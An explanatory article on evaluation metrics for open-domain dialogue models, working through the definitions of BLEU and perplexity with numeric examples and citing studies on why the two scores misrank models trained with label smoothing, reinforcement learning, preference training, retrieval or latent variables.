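# Why BLEU and perplexity cannot rank dialogue models trained with different objectives

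## BLEU, perplexity and the ways dialogue models are trained

An open-domain dialogue model is a program that converses on any subject, without a fixed task such as booking a flight. Researchers have to show how a new model compares with older ones, but paying people to rate thousands of replies is slow and expensive. So for more than a decade their papers have also reported automatic scores, very often BLEU and perplexity. Both rely on a test set of recorded human conversations. Researchers cut each conversation at some point and compare the model against the next human turn, called the reference reply. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases the model's reply shares with the reference reply, and perplexity measures how well the model predicts the reference reply.

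Comparing dialogue models by BLEU and perplexity becomes a problem when the models were trained differently. For example, two chat models may use the same network, but one was trained only to predict what people say next, while the other was trained further to avoid repeating itself or to produce replies that a judge rates highly. A results table gives BLEU and perplexity for both, and a reader wants to know which model is better to talk to.

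*STRIDE-ED* (Ji, Fan and colleagues, 2026) has a table comparing differently trained versions of a model for empathetic conversation. The full model first learned from example replies, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded it for using the right format, reading the user's emotion correctly and choosing the right strategy for responding. The table also includes a version that skipped the second stage and a version with no training on the task.

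| Version of the model | BLEU-1 (higher is better) | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 24.66 | 9.26 |
| No reinforcement learning | 23.52 | 2.03 |
| No training on the task | 14.86 | 1.09 |

BLEU and perplexity rank the three versions in exactly opposite orders. Ji and colleagues take their full model's lower perplexity than older systems as a sign of fluency, but they take the even lower perplexity of the version without reinforcement learning as a sign of "generic and uncalibrated outputs". Either interpretation could be right for its own comparison, but perplexity isn't much use for ranking models if both lower and higher values can count in a model's favour.

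### How BLEU works

Human evaluations of machine translation could take months, so in 2002 four IBM researchers proposed BLEU as a cheap substitute. *BLEU*, by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, assumes that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one, and sets out to measure that closeness.

BLEU is based on n-gram precision, the share of the machine's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the human reference. With a simple count, the output "the the the the the the the" would score a perfect 7/7 against the reference "The cat is on the mat", because every word in the output occurs in the reference. BLEU therefore clips the count, counting each word at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in that sentence, so the precision drops to 2/7.

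Long matches are rarer than short ones, so precision falls steeply as n grows, and single words would dominate an ordinary average. BLEU therefore takes the geometric mean of the precisions. The number in a score's name is the length of the longest n-gram counted, so BLEU-1 counts only single words and BLEU-4 counts runs of one to four words. Four is the usual maximum. Papineni and colleagues found that it matched human judgments best, though three and five did about as well.

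One loophole remains, which is to write almost nothing. The two-word output "of the" gets full marks for precision against references of sixteen words or more. To close it, BLEU multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP. If c is the length of the machine's output and r the length of the reference, BP is 1 when c is greater than r, and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise. With p₁ for the clipped precision of single words, p₂ for that of word pairs and so on, the whole score is

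BLEU-N = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

It runs from 0 to 1, and many papers multiply it by 100.

If the reference reply is "i love going to the beach" and the model's reply is "i love the beach", all four of the model's words occur in the reference, so p₁ = 4/4. Of its three word pairs, "i love" and "the beach" match and "love the" does not, so p₂ = 2/3. The reply has four words and the reference has six, so the brevity penalty is exp(1 − 6/4) = exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. BLEU-2 is then 0.61 × √(1 × 2/3), roughly 0.50. BLEU-4 also uses three-word and four-word runs. The reply shares none with the reference, and because BLEU takes a geometric mean, a single zero makes the whole score zero. To avoid this, most software now smooths the counts, for instance by adding a small amount to the zeros. The BLEU-4 of a single short reply then depends a good deal on the smoothing method.

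Papineni and colleagues knew about the zeros but were not worried, because they did not intend BLEU for single sentences. They add up the n-gram counts over the entire test set before dividing, and in a test set of reasonable size a precision of zero almost never occurs. They also acknowledged that scores on individual sentences will often disagree with human judgement. For example, a system that writes "East Asian economy" loses points if every reference has "economy of East Asia". They averaged over many sentences and used several references by translators with different styles so that such mismatches would affect all systems alike.

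The BLEU score depends on the number of references. The same human translator scored 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two. When Papineni and colleagues used a single reference per text, drawn at random from several translators, their five systems kept the same order. But they were testing translation, where every reference expresses the same meaning, and two good replies in a conversation can mean entirely different things. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a friend who suggests seeing a movie. The reference reply declines and asks to do something active. The model's reply, which accepts and mentions a new film about Turing, gets a BLEU score of 0.

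### How perplexity works

Perplexity doesn't look at anything the model writes. The model receives the conversation so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The evaluator notes the probability of the token that the person really used, then feeds that token in and moves on to the next one, until the reference reply ends. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability:

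perplexity = exp(−(log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log q_T) / T)

where q₁ to q_T are the probabilities that the model gave to the T tokens of the reference replies.

Suppose a reference reply has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. Their product is 1/128, or 2^(−7). The perplexity is the fourth root of the inverse of that product, 2^(7/4), or about 3.4. This is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens at each step. Google's chatbot paper *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) describes perplexity as a measure of how accurately the model "anticipates what people will say next". Lower is better, and the minimum is 1, which a model reaches if it gives every reference token a probability of 1.

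Perplexity scores are meaningful only when compared with others from the same test set. *A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) reports a perplexity of 8 on chats from a computer helpdesk and 17 on film subtitles. The higher score does not mean the model was worse at conversation in the second experiment, because film characters are less predictable than helpdesk staff and the two experiments used vocabularies of different sizes. The fair comparison was with a simpler n-gram model, a table of word-sequence frequencies, which scored 18 and 28 on the same two sets.

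Papers also use the abbreviation PPL for more than one quantity. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) reports PPL for a dozen systems, and a note explains that a separate language model computed it from the systems' own outputs. This PPL measures how predictable a system's replies are to that other model. It may be a reasonable gauge of fluency, and the same model scores every system, but it doesn't measure how well a system predicts human replies. *PRCCF* (2026), another paper on emotional-support chat, describes PPL as the model's confidence in generation. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a survey of the same field, gives the standard definition, which is how well the model predicts a sequence.

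Ji and colleagues describe the perplexity in their table as a measure of fluency, but they do not say which text they scored. A perplexity of 1.09 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.92 per token. A model with no training on these conversations is very unlikely to assign that much probability to a human's replies, but it could easily assign that much to its own output. The column may well not be perplexity on reference replies, in which case it does not measure how well any of the three versions predicts human text.

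### Ways of training a dialogue model

The standard method is maximum-likelihood training, which adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of each token in the human replies from a large collection of conversations. In Vinyals and Le's toy example, one person says "ABC", the other answers "WXYZ", and the model learns to produce "WXYZ" when given "ABC". Training minimizes a loss, the average negative log-probability of the human tokens, which is the logarithm of perplexity. A model trained this way is therefore optimized for the same measure that is later used to evaluate it on different conversations.

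Maximum likelihood may not be the right training objective for dialogue. Vinyals and Le wrote that their model converses well "despite optimizing the wrong objective function". They reasoned that people talk to exchange information and reach longer-term goals, which predicting the next sentence does not capture. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) reports that models trained by maximum likelihood tend to answer "I don't know" to almost anything, because that reply is frequent in the data and fits nearly every context. It also reports that two copies of such a model fall into loops when they talk to each other.

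Researchers have changed the training in many ways to cure such faults, or for other reasons:

- Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the human's actual next token to all the other tokens, so that training never pushes the model towards complete certainty.
- Unlikelihood training adds a term that lowers the probability of chosen unwanted tokens, such as words that the reply has already used.
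- A latent-variable model first draws a hidden random quantity, which may come to stand for something like topic or mood, and then words its reply to fit.
- Reinforcement learning has the model write replies of its own, gives each one a numerical reward and makes the well-rewarded ones more probable.
- Preference training takes pairs of replies to the same message and shifts probability towards the one that people, or a model of their preferences, liked better.
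- A retrieval model writes nothing and picks a reply from a stored collection, having learned to score the true reply to a message above wrong ones.

Retrieval models are the hardest to compare by perplexity. Huang, Zhu and Gao (2020), in *Challenges in Building Intelligent Open-domain Dialog Systems*, explain that such a model usually learns from one true reply and some false ones, often drawn at random from the data. The model gives each whole reply a matching score and produces no token probabilities to average, so it has no perplexity. Liu and colleagues left perplexity out of their comparison of metrics partly for this reason.

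*Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) describes preference training for a medical chatbot. In each pair, the preferred reply was a rewritten, more soothing answer, and the rejected reply was the doctor's original. The training raised the probability of the rewritten answers and lowered that of the originals. If it succeeded, perplexity measured on the doctors' original answers should therefore get worse.

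### From probabilities to a reply

Dialogue models other than retrieval models assign probabilities to tokens, and decoding turns those probabilities into a reply. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each position. Beam search keeps several partial replies at once and returns the most probable complete reply it finds. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same message can get a different reply each time.

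*Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models* (2015) reports on a network trained on film scripts. With beam search, most of its replies were stock phrases such as "I don't know" or "I'm sorry". When the researchers sampled from the same network instead, the replies had plenty of topic-specific words and often stayed on the subject. The model's perplexity was the same in both cases, but its BLEU score would depend on which set of replies was scored. BLEU therefore measures a model together with its decoding method. If two papers decode differently, a gap in BLEU between their models could come from the models or from the decoding.

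### Checking a score against people

The usual way to test an automatic score is to correlate it with human ratings. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it is 1 whenever a higher score always goes with a higher rating, however uneven the gaps between ratings. If four replies get automatic scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and human ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the Spearman correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is about 0.89.

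The correlation between automatic scores and human ratings depends more on whether each data point is a reply or a model than on the choice of formula. In a reply-level correlation, each data point is one reply, with its automatic score and its human rating. Liu and colleagues used this method on replies to Twitter messages and to technical questions about the Ubuntu operating system. In a system-level correlation, each data point is a whole model, with its average score and average rating over many replies. Averaging cancels much of the noise, so a score that is nearly useless for telling two replies apart can still put whole models in a sensible order, which is all a results table needs.

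System-level correlations are usually calculated from only a few systems, which weakens them as evidence. The correlation of 0.99 that Papineni and colleagues reported when they introduced BLEU came from three commercial translation programs and two human translators. The humans scored far above the machines on both BLEU and human ratings, and five points arranged that way can easily produce a high correlation. The result also depends on which systems are included. If every model in a study was trained with maximum likelihood, a strong correlation is evidence about models of that kind, but it doesn't show whether the correlation would hold if one of them were trained with a different objective.

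### How the scores reached dialogue research

Dialogue researchers adopted BLEU along with the methods of machine translation. Ritter, Cherry and Dolan (2011), in *Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media*, treated a reply as a translation of the message before it and trained a standard translation system on about 1.3 million Twitter conversations. They tried BLEU because translation researchers used it, with one reference reply per message. All the scores were below 2 out of 100, though BLEU picked the same winner as human judges in four comparisons out of five. Ritter and colleagues concluded that this agreement was perhaps not enough to be immediately useful. They also chose not to tune their system automatically against a score, because they considered automatic evaluation of replies an open problem.

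Other papers adopted BLEU less cautiously over the next few years, and Liu and colleagues list several of them. One tried to restore multiple references by retrieving up to fifteen extra replies from elsewhere in the data, while another used only one reference.

Perplexity came from language modelling, the task of predicting the next word in a text, and dialogue research adopted it in 2015, along with neural networks. Vinyals and Le used it as their main metric. *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models* argues that, because a message has many possible answers, it makes sense to measure how much probability the model assigns to the exact answer that occurred. The same paper concedes that nobody knew how well perplexity tracks the goal of coherent dialogue. *Attention with Intention for a Neural Network Conversation Model* (2015) also reports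 perplexity, "though it may have drawbacks".

In 2015 it was fairly safe to compare neural dialogue models by BLEU and perplexity, because nearly all the models being compared had the same training objective. A year later, Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a chatbot to keep a conversation going, and dropped both scores from their main evaluation. They reasoned that scores rewarding closeness to the human reply were the wrong test for a system that did not aim at the most probable reply. Instead, they counted how many turns a simulated conversation lasted, measured the variety of the wording and asked human judges.

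Some dialogue papers still used BLEU in 2026. *PRCCF* lists it and perplexity among its standard metrics, and *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning* describes a chatbot trained on human preferences and evaluated with BLEU, ROUGE (a similar word-overlap score from text summarisation) and cosine similarity.

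## What each score rewards, worked out from its definition

Perplexity depends only on a model's probabilities and BLEU only on its finished replies, so either score can change while the other stays the same. Suppose a model decodes greedily, and further training raises the probability of its most likely token from 0.4 to 0.9 at every step. Its replies and BLEU score stay the same, but its perplexity may change a great deal. A new decoding method can change the replies and BLEU score without changing the perplexity.

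Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, measured how much difference decoding can make. They trained a model on 37.3 million pairs of comments and replies from Reddit and sampled from it at two temperatures. A temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and 0.7 shifts probability towards the likelier tokens. Crowdworkers then rated how typical each reply was. The model scored 0.56 at the higher temperature and 0.92 at the lower one, on a scale where 0 means that these ratings alone perfectly separate its replies from people's and 1 means that they can't separate them at all. Lowering the temperature also reduced its diversity score from 1.00 to 0.57. Perplexity, as papers usually calculate it, is the same at both temperatures. Hashimoto and colleagues complain that papers often print perplexity next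 to human ratings of beam-search output, which makes a model appear both varied and good when it can only be one or the other, depending on how it is run.

In *Sparse Text Generation*, Martins, Marinho and Martins (2020) decoded one model in several ways on PersonaChat, a collection of conversations between people playing assigned characters. The methods included top-k sampling, which draws from the k most probable tokens (here ten), and nucleus sampling, which draws from the most probable tokens that together make up a set share of the probability (here 90%). The researchers scored the replies by word-overlap F1, a simpler measure related to BLEU that combines word precision and word recall. Twelve volunteers also held 30 conversations each with models using the different methods.

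| Decoding of the same model | Word-overlap F1 | Engagement, rated 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 21.79 | 2.5 |
| Top-k sampling | 17.34 | 3.3 |
| Nucleus sampling | 15.98 | 3.3 |

Perplexity can't distinguish the three rows, and F1 puts the least engaging one on top.

### Perplexity is lowest for a model that matches all human replies

For a given conversation, let p(y) be the probability that a person gives the reply y, and q(y) the probability that the model gives to the same reply. The reference reply is a random draw from p. The model's average negative log-probability on it is the cross-entropy, and replacing ln q(y) with ln p(y) − ln(p(y)/q(y)) splits it in two:

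−Σ p(y) ln q(y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y))

The first term on the right is the entropy of human replies. It depends only on how varied people's replies are, so no model can reduce it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the human distribution to the model. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the model gives every reply exactly the probability that people do. Dividing the cross-entropy by the average number of tokens in a reply and taking the exponential gives perplexity. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) describes perplexity as an estimate of this cross-entropy from held-out data.

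Suppose people answer "What are you doing this weekend?" in one of five ways, all equally likely and all six words long:

- "i am going climbing with sam"
- "i have to be at work"
- "i am taking mum out dancing"
- "probably going to repaint the kitchen"
- "my band is playing in leeds"

The entropy is ln 5, or 1.61 nats (a nat is the unit of information when logarithms are natural). Over six words, this gives a lowest possible perplexity of 5^(1/6), or about 1.31. A model that gives 96% of its probability to the climbing reply and 1% to each of the others can produce only good human replies, yet its cross-entropy is 3.69 nats and its perplexity is 1.85. The extra 2.08 nats are the KL divergence, which here is entirely a penalty for lack of variety.

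The penalty for bad replies is much milder. A reply that no person would give has p(y) = 0 and drops out of the sum, so it worsens the score only by taking probability away from human replies. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) show how this asymmetry affects a model too simple to match the data. They fitted a single bell-shaped distribution to data drawn from a mixture of several. Minimizing KL divergence gave a broad fit that covered all the data but also put a lot of probability where there was no data. Two other objectives gave a narrow fit that matched one cluster well and missed the rest. The narrow fit may well be better if only the quality of individual samples matters, but its perplexity would be worse.

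### BLEU is highest for a consensus reply

BLEU compares the model's reply with whichever human reply happened to be recorded. A model can't know which one that will be, so the best it can do is to maximize its expected score over all the replies that people might have given. For single words this is easy to work out. Take a candidate reply of n different words, the same length as the reference reply, so that there is no brevity penalty. Its BLEU-1 is the number of its words that occur in the reference reply, divided by n. The expected value is

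expected BLEU-1 = (1/n) × Σ P(word w occurs in a random human reply)

where the sum runs over the words of the candidate. Each word contributes its own chance of turning up, whatever the other words are. The best candidate is therefore made of the n words that are most likely to occur in human replies, even if no person would ever combine them.

In the weekend example, one candidate could be the bland "i am going to be out", and another could be the specific "my band is playing in leeds", which is one of the five human replies.

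| Reference reply | Bland candidate | Specific candidate |
|---|---|---|
| i am going climbing with sam | 3/6 | 0/6 |
| i have to be at work | 3/6 | 0/6 |
| i am taking mum out dancing | 3/6 | 0/6 |
| probably going to repaint the kitchen | 2/6 | 0/6 |
| my band is playing in leeds | 0/6 | 6/6 |
| **Expected BLEU-1** | **0.37** | **0.20** |

The bland reply beats all five human replies, the best of which (climbing) has an expected score of 0.33. A model that matched people perfectly and sampled its replies would average 0.28 and have the lowest possible perplexity, 1.31. A model that was certain to say "i am going to be out" would average 0.37 and have infinite perplexity, so BLEU-1 and perplexity rank these two models in opposite orders.

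Longer n-grams reduce the bland candidate's advantage. With the counts pooled over the five references, BLEU-2 is 0.27 for the bland candidate and 0.20 for the specific one. On BLEU-4 the specific candidate scores higher, because the bland one shares no run of four words with any reference. But this example favors specific candidates, because with only five possible replies they have a one-in-five chance of a perfect match. Real messages have a huge number of possible replies, so exact matches are rare, and most of the remaining overlap comes from common words and stock phrases. In the ConvAI2 chatbot competition, a fixed nonsense sentence of common words would have scored higher than every entrant on word-overlap F1.

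Some systems are designed to choose the consensus reply. Minimum Bayes risk decoding draws a pool of outputs from a model and returns the one most similar, on average, to the others. This maximizes expected overlap, using the model's own samples in place of human replies. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, tested it on translation with several word-overlap and character-overlap scores. It overused common words, though less than beam search did. They attribute the overuse to rare words having low expected overlap, because they seldom appear in the other samples. When BLEU was the similarity measure, the translations were also too short. From Azerbaijani to English, they averaged 14.4 tokens, compared with 15.5 in the human translations.

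The pull towards a compromise should harm conversation more than translation, because good replies to one message can be of different kinds, such as a question, an offer or a statement. Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, give the example of a customer-service model told either to list steps for fixing a router or to draft an email asking for a replacement, but not both. The candidate with the highest expected similarity did a little of each. They also built 3,000 sets of candidates that mixed different kinds of reply. The candidate with the highest expected similarity was also the most representative of its own kind in 36% of sets when similarity was measured with BERTScore, and in 48% with BLEURT. Both scores use neural networks to compare meaning, so replacing BLEU with a score that recognizes synonyms doesn't remove the pull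 towards a compromise. Making the selection sensitive to the kinds of reply raised the win rate against GPT-4o on MT-Bench, a test of instruction-following, by up to 13.7 percentage points.

### How far perplexity and quality can separate

Low perplexity doesn't guarantee good replies. Theis and colleagues give a short proof for image models, which they credit to van den Oord and Dambre, and it carries over to dialogue. Take a good dialogue model g and a useless one, n, that strings random words together. For each message, a combined model m follows g with probability 0.01 and n with probability 0.99. For any reply y,

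m(y) = 0.01 g(y) + 0.99 n(y) ≥ 0.01 g(y)

and therefore −ln m(y) ≤ −ln g(y) + ln 100. The combined model loses at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, on each reply, however long the reply is. If replies average 20 tokens, that is 0.23 nats per token, which multiplies perplexity by at most 1.26. With replies of that length, a version of Vinyals and Le's neural model that produced nonsense 99 times out of 100 would score no worse than about 21 on film subtitles, instead of 17, and would still comfortably beat their n-gram model's 28.

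This works because the evaluator feeds the human's words into the model one at a time. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 words, the useless model gives each the same probability, and the good model gives the human's first word a probability of 0.1. After that one word, the odds are about 50 to 1 that the reply comes from the good model, so the combined model predicts the rest of the reply almost exactly as the good model would. In a real conversation, the combined model has to choose the first word itself, and it nearly always starts with nonsense and continues with more.

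The proof is weaker for dialogue than for images. Theis and colleagues point out that models of images as small as 32 by 32 pixels can differ by thousands of nats, which makes a loss of 4.6 nats negligible. For five-token replies, the same loss could multiply perplexity by 2.5, which any results table would show. Less extreme faults are harder to see, however. A model that produces nonsense half the time loses at most ln 2 nats per reply, which raises perplexity by no more than 3.5% when replies have 20 tokens. Theis and colleagues also replace the bad component with one that reproduces training examples. Then 99% of the outputs look real, and the loss is still at most 4.6 nats.

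A model can also produce good replies and have very poor perplexity. Hashimoto and colleagues note that an otherwise perfect model has infinite perplexity if it gives one test sentence zero probability, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Most dialogue models never assign a probability of exactly zero, but they can come close. A single token with a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 nats to the negative log-likelihood, enough to double the perplexity of a 20-token reply.

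Martins and colleagues trained a separate model with entmax, which lets a model assign implausible words a probability of exactly zero. Volunteers rated its conversations 3.9 for engagement, higher than any of the three decoding methods in the table above, but a single zero-probability word in the test set would make its perplexity infinite. To get finite numbers, the researchers added a small constant to every probability before calculating perplexity. The volunteers found entmax, nucleus sampling and greedy decoding equally fluent, but their adjusted perplexities were 17.10 for entmax, 26.98 for nucleus sampling and 1,031.79 for greedy decoding, which in effect gives all the probability to one token at each step.

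### A theorem about confident Transformers

The combined model is an artificial construction, but *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for the decoder-only Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. In its copying task, the model reads a string of bits followed by a stop symbol and must then output the same string, so each input has one correct output.

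The proof relies on a continuity theorem from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025). The theorem applies if the numbers that encode each token's position stay within fixed bounds however long the input gets, which is true of most methods in common use. If two inputs have the same length and last token, and differ in a small enough share of their positions, the model gives them almost the same next-token probabilities. Pasten and colleagues checked this by giving language models a string of 190 zeros and then changing one zero at random. No model's next token changed in any of 100 trials.

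Veličković and colleagues also assume that the model always outputs its most probable token, that no log-probability goes below some fixed floor, and that there is an endless bit string of which the model copies every initial stretch correctly, giving each right bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, with γ below one half. The argument then takes three steps:

1. Take a long stretch of that string and flip one bit. The share of changed positions is tiny, so the model's probabilities hardly move.
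2. The model therefore outputs the original string, which is now the wrong answer.
3. Only the flipped bit gets a bad log-probability. Because of the floor that penalty is limited, and averaging over a longer and longer string shrinks it towards zero.

The logarithm of perplexity on the string that the model gets right is at most −ln(1 − γ). For long enough strings, the logarithm of perplexity on the string that the model gets wrong is at most only slightly above that bound. If the model is completely certain, the logarithm of perplexity on the wrong string tends to zero, the best possible score, as the strings get longer.

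Their definition of perplexity is slightly unusual because the model continues from its own output instead of from the correct bits. This matters little here, because with the correct bits as input, the argument would fail to cover only one more bit, the one right after the flipped bit, and that also has little effect on the average over a long string. In experiments with a small Transformer trained on copying and with Google's Gemma 3 4B, the perplexities of a string of zeros and of the same string ending in a one got closer as the strings got longer, while the chance of copying the second string correctly fell sharply. Gemma's results were noisy, partly because it sometimes tried to end its answer early.

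The theorem matters less for chat than for long documents. Suppose a model gives probability 0.99 to every correct bit except one flipped bit, which it gives 0.001. Over 1,000 bits its perplexity is 1.017, barely above the 1.010 it would have with no error. Over 20 bits, the same error raises perplexity to 1.43. Most conversational replies are closer to 20 tokens than to 1,000, so one badly predicted token still noticeably raises a reply's perplexity.

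### Confidence can outweigh accuracy

Veličković and colleagues therefore also examine a case with no averaging over long strings. A model answers questions with two possible answers. It always gives the same probability c, its confidence, to the answer it chooses, and it is right in a share a of cases. The logarithm of its perplexity is

−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

A model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.80 scores 0.50 nats. A model that is right 85% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 scores 0.70 nats. The more accurate model has the worse perplexity because each mistake adds 4.6 nats to its total, while its higher confidence reduces the loss on each correct answer only slightly. At that confidence, it would need to be right 89% of the time to match the first model's score. Veličković and colleagues plot these break-even points as curves of equal perplexity. At a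 confidence of 1, the required accuracy is 100%.

Too little confidence also worsens the score. A model that is right 90% of the time with a confidence of only 0.60 scores 0.55 nats, which is worse than the model that is right 80% of the time. For any accuracy, the score is best when confidence equals accuracy.

Perplexity is defensible here for anyone who uses the model's probabilities, since a model that assigns 99% probability to its answers and is wrong 15% of the time gives misleading probabilities. But a person chatting with the model sees only the chosen answer, and for that person the model that is right 85% of the time is better. Many added training terms change a model's confidence, so this problem especially affects comparisons between training objectives.

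### How often the scores go wrong in practice

These arguments prove that a model with better perplexity can produce worse dialogue, but not that this usually happens. Real chatbots aren't designed to produce nonsense 99% of the time, and their confidence isn't fixed at one level. Experiments are needed to measure how often ranking by perplexity puts the worse model first.

Veličković and colleagues ran an experiment on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. They trained a Transformer on strings of up to 16 bits and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On new strings of the same lengths, the logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of −0.94 with accuracy, so perplexity predicted accuracy very well. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation turned positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities. All the copies came from a single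 training run with a single objective, so changing the test data was enough to reverse the correlation.

The problem also affects comparisons between published systems. *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (2026) tested alternatives to ordinary perplexity for models that generate speech. The alternatives correlated better with human ratings and changed the models' relative standing. They also placed the best model much closer to human level than perplexity had.

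Theis and colleagues cautioned in 2015 that the correlation between a model's likelihood and its ability to fool human observers might disappear among models trained with different objectives. An earlier study had found a positive correlation in image models, but all of those models were trained to minimize KL divergence.

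## Why added training terms make perplexities hard to compare

A table that compares the perplexities of an ordinary dialogue model and one trained with an added term can mislead in two ways. The perplexities may be on different scales because the researchers averaged over different units of text or exponentiated different quantities, which can often be fixed by recalculating them consistently. Or they may be on the same scale, but the added term pulled one model away from the human distribution of replies, and models that match that distribution more closely get better perplexities. Recalculating can't fix this second problem because the arithmetic is already correct.

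### Different tokenizers

Perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models score the same reference reply. One model's tokenizer cuts it into 12 tokens, and the model's perplexity is 20. The other's cuts it into 15 tokens, and the perplexity is 12. The total cost of the reply, meaning its negative log-probability, is the number of tokens times the logarithm of perplexity:

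12 × ln 20 = 35.9 nats

15 × ln 12 = 37.3 nats

The second model has a much lower perplexity, but it gives the reply only about a quarter of the probability that the first model gives it.

A model can get a lower perplexity because its tokenizer splits more words. One tokenizer may keep "Word" whole while another cuts it into "Wo" and "rd", and "rd" is easy to predict after "Wo". *Ask a Local* (Creo, Cerezo-Costas et al., 2025) compared several models' perplexities word by word to detect false statements. Averaging over tokens would have given lower perplexities to the models that split more words, so it used the highest perplexity among each word's tokens instead.

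For a whole test set, the usual remedy is to divide the total cost by a count that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. If the reply above has 50 characters, the perplexities per character are exp(35.9/50) = 2.05 and exp(37.3/50) = 2.11, which puts the two models in the right order. *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020) uses this measure and notes that the choice of characters is arbitrary, since words would also do. Bits per byte is a common alternative:

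bits per byte = total cost in nats / (number of bytes × ln 2)

An unaccented English letter takes one byte, so the two models score 1.04 and 1.08 bits per byte. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for language models, specifies this measure for comparisons where vocabularies have to differ, and *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula. The evaluation software described in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) reports bits per byte along with perplexity per byte and per word. On a fixed test set, all these measures rank models identically because each divides every model's total by the same number. The choice of measure matters only when comparing results across languages. A Khmer character typically takes three bytes, as *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out, so dividing by bytes makes Khmer text appear easier to predict.

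Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, argue that bits per byte isn't neutral between tokenizers either. They scored untrained models that gave every token the same probability. A larger vocabulary increases the bits per token but cuts the text into fewer tokens, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, bits per byte was lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Scores for two published tokenizers with vocabularies of 200,000 tokens differed by 0.88 bits per byte. They also prove that a metric can't give all untrained models the same score if it also gives identical predictions identical scores and gives the best score only to the true distribution.

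This is a serious problem for measuring how much each model learned, but a smaller one for comparing how well models predict human replies. A measure of prediction should show when one untrained model gives those replies a higher probability than another does. Schaeffer and Koyejo's results for trained models are more worrying. They used 85 versions of one network that differed in tokenizer but learned from the same documents, and compared bits per byte with scores on four tests of grammar, mathematics and programming. The strongest correlation was only −0.30. None of the tests involved conversation, but the result suggests that normalizing by bytes makes losses comparable without making them a good guide to ability.

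Two smaller distortions remain even after normalization. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) notes that a sentence can correspond to many token sequences, of which the tokenizer produces only one. Any probability the model gives to the others is left out of the calculation, so the computed perplexity is slightly too high. The second distortion affects older dialogue models, many of which replaced every word outside a fixed vocabulary with a single "unknown" token. Predicting that some rare word comes next is much easier than predicting which one, so a smaller vocabulary lowers perplexity, and dividing by characters doesn't correct for this.

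### Penalties left in the loss and models without a likelihood

Exponentiating a training loss that still contains the added term doesn't give a perplexity. Suppose a model is trained with label smoothing, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 10% of the target probability spread evenly over all of them. Suppose also that the human's next token is always completely predictable, and the model has learned its target perfectly. It gives the right token a probability of 0.9, so its perplexity is 1/0.9, or 1.11. But its smoothed loss is 1.41 nats, because that loss also includes terms for the 49,999 wrong tokens, and exponentiating it gives 4.1. A results table alone won't reveal this mistake, so the paper has to state that the test loss contained only the log-probabilities of the human tokens.

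Some other models have no suitable probability to report. A retrieval model's matching scores can be turned into probabilities over its candidate replies, but the resulting perplexity measures the choice among whole replies. With 20 candidates, random guessing gives a perplexity of 20, which can't be compared with a perplexity of 20 per token. Adversarial training adjusts a model until a second network, trained to tell the model's replies from human ones, can no longer do so. Perplexity can be calculated as usual if the model still generates one token at a time, but if it converts random noise directly into text, there may be no practical way to calculate the probability of a particular human reply.

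### Latent-variable models

For a latent-variable model, the probability of a reference reply x after a conversation c is an average over every possible value of z, the hidden quantity that the model draws before wording its reply:

p(x|c) = ∫ p(x|z,c) p(z|c) dz

In practice z is a long list of numbers, and nobody can compute this integral exactly. Training therefore uses a second network, the recognition network, which takes the reference reply as input and proposes values of z that suit it. If q(z|x,c) is the distribution it proposes, then

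−ln p(x|c) ≤ reconstruction cost + KL cost

The reconstruction loss is the average of −ln p(x|z,c) over values of z drawn from q(z|x,c). The KL term is the KL divergence from q(z|x,c) to p(z|c), the distribution of z that the model uses when it isn't given the reply x. Their sum is an upper bound on the reply's true negative log-likelihood, −ln p(x|c).

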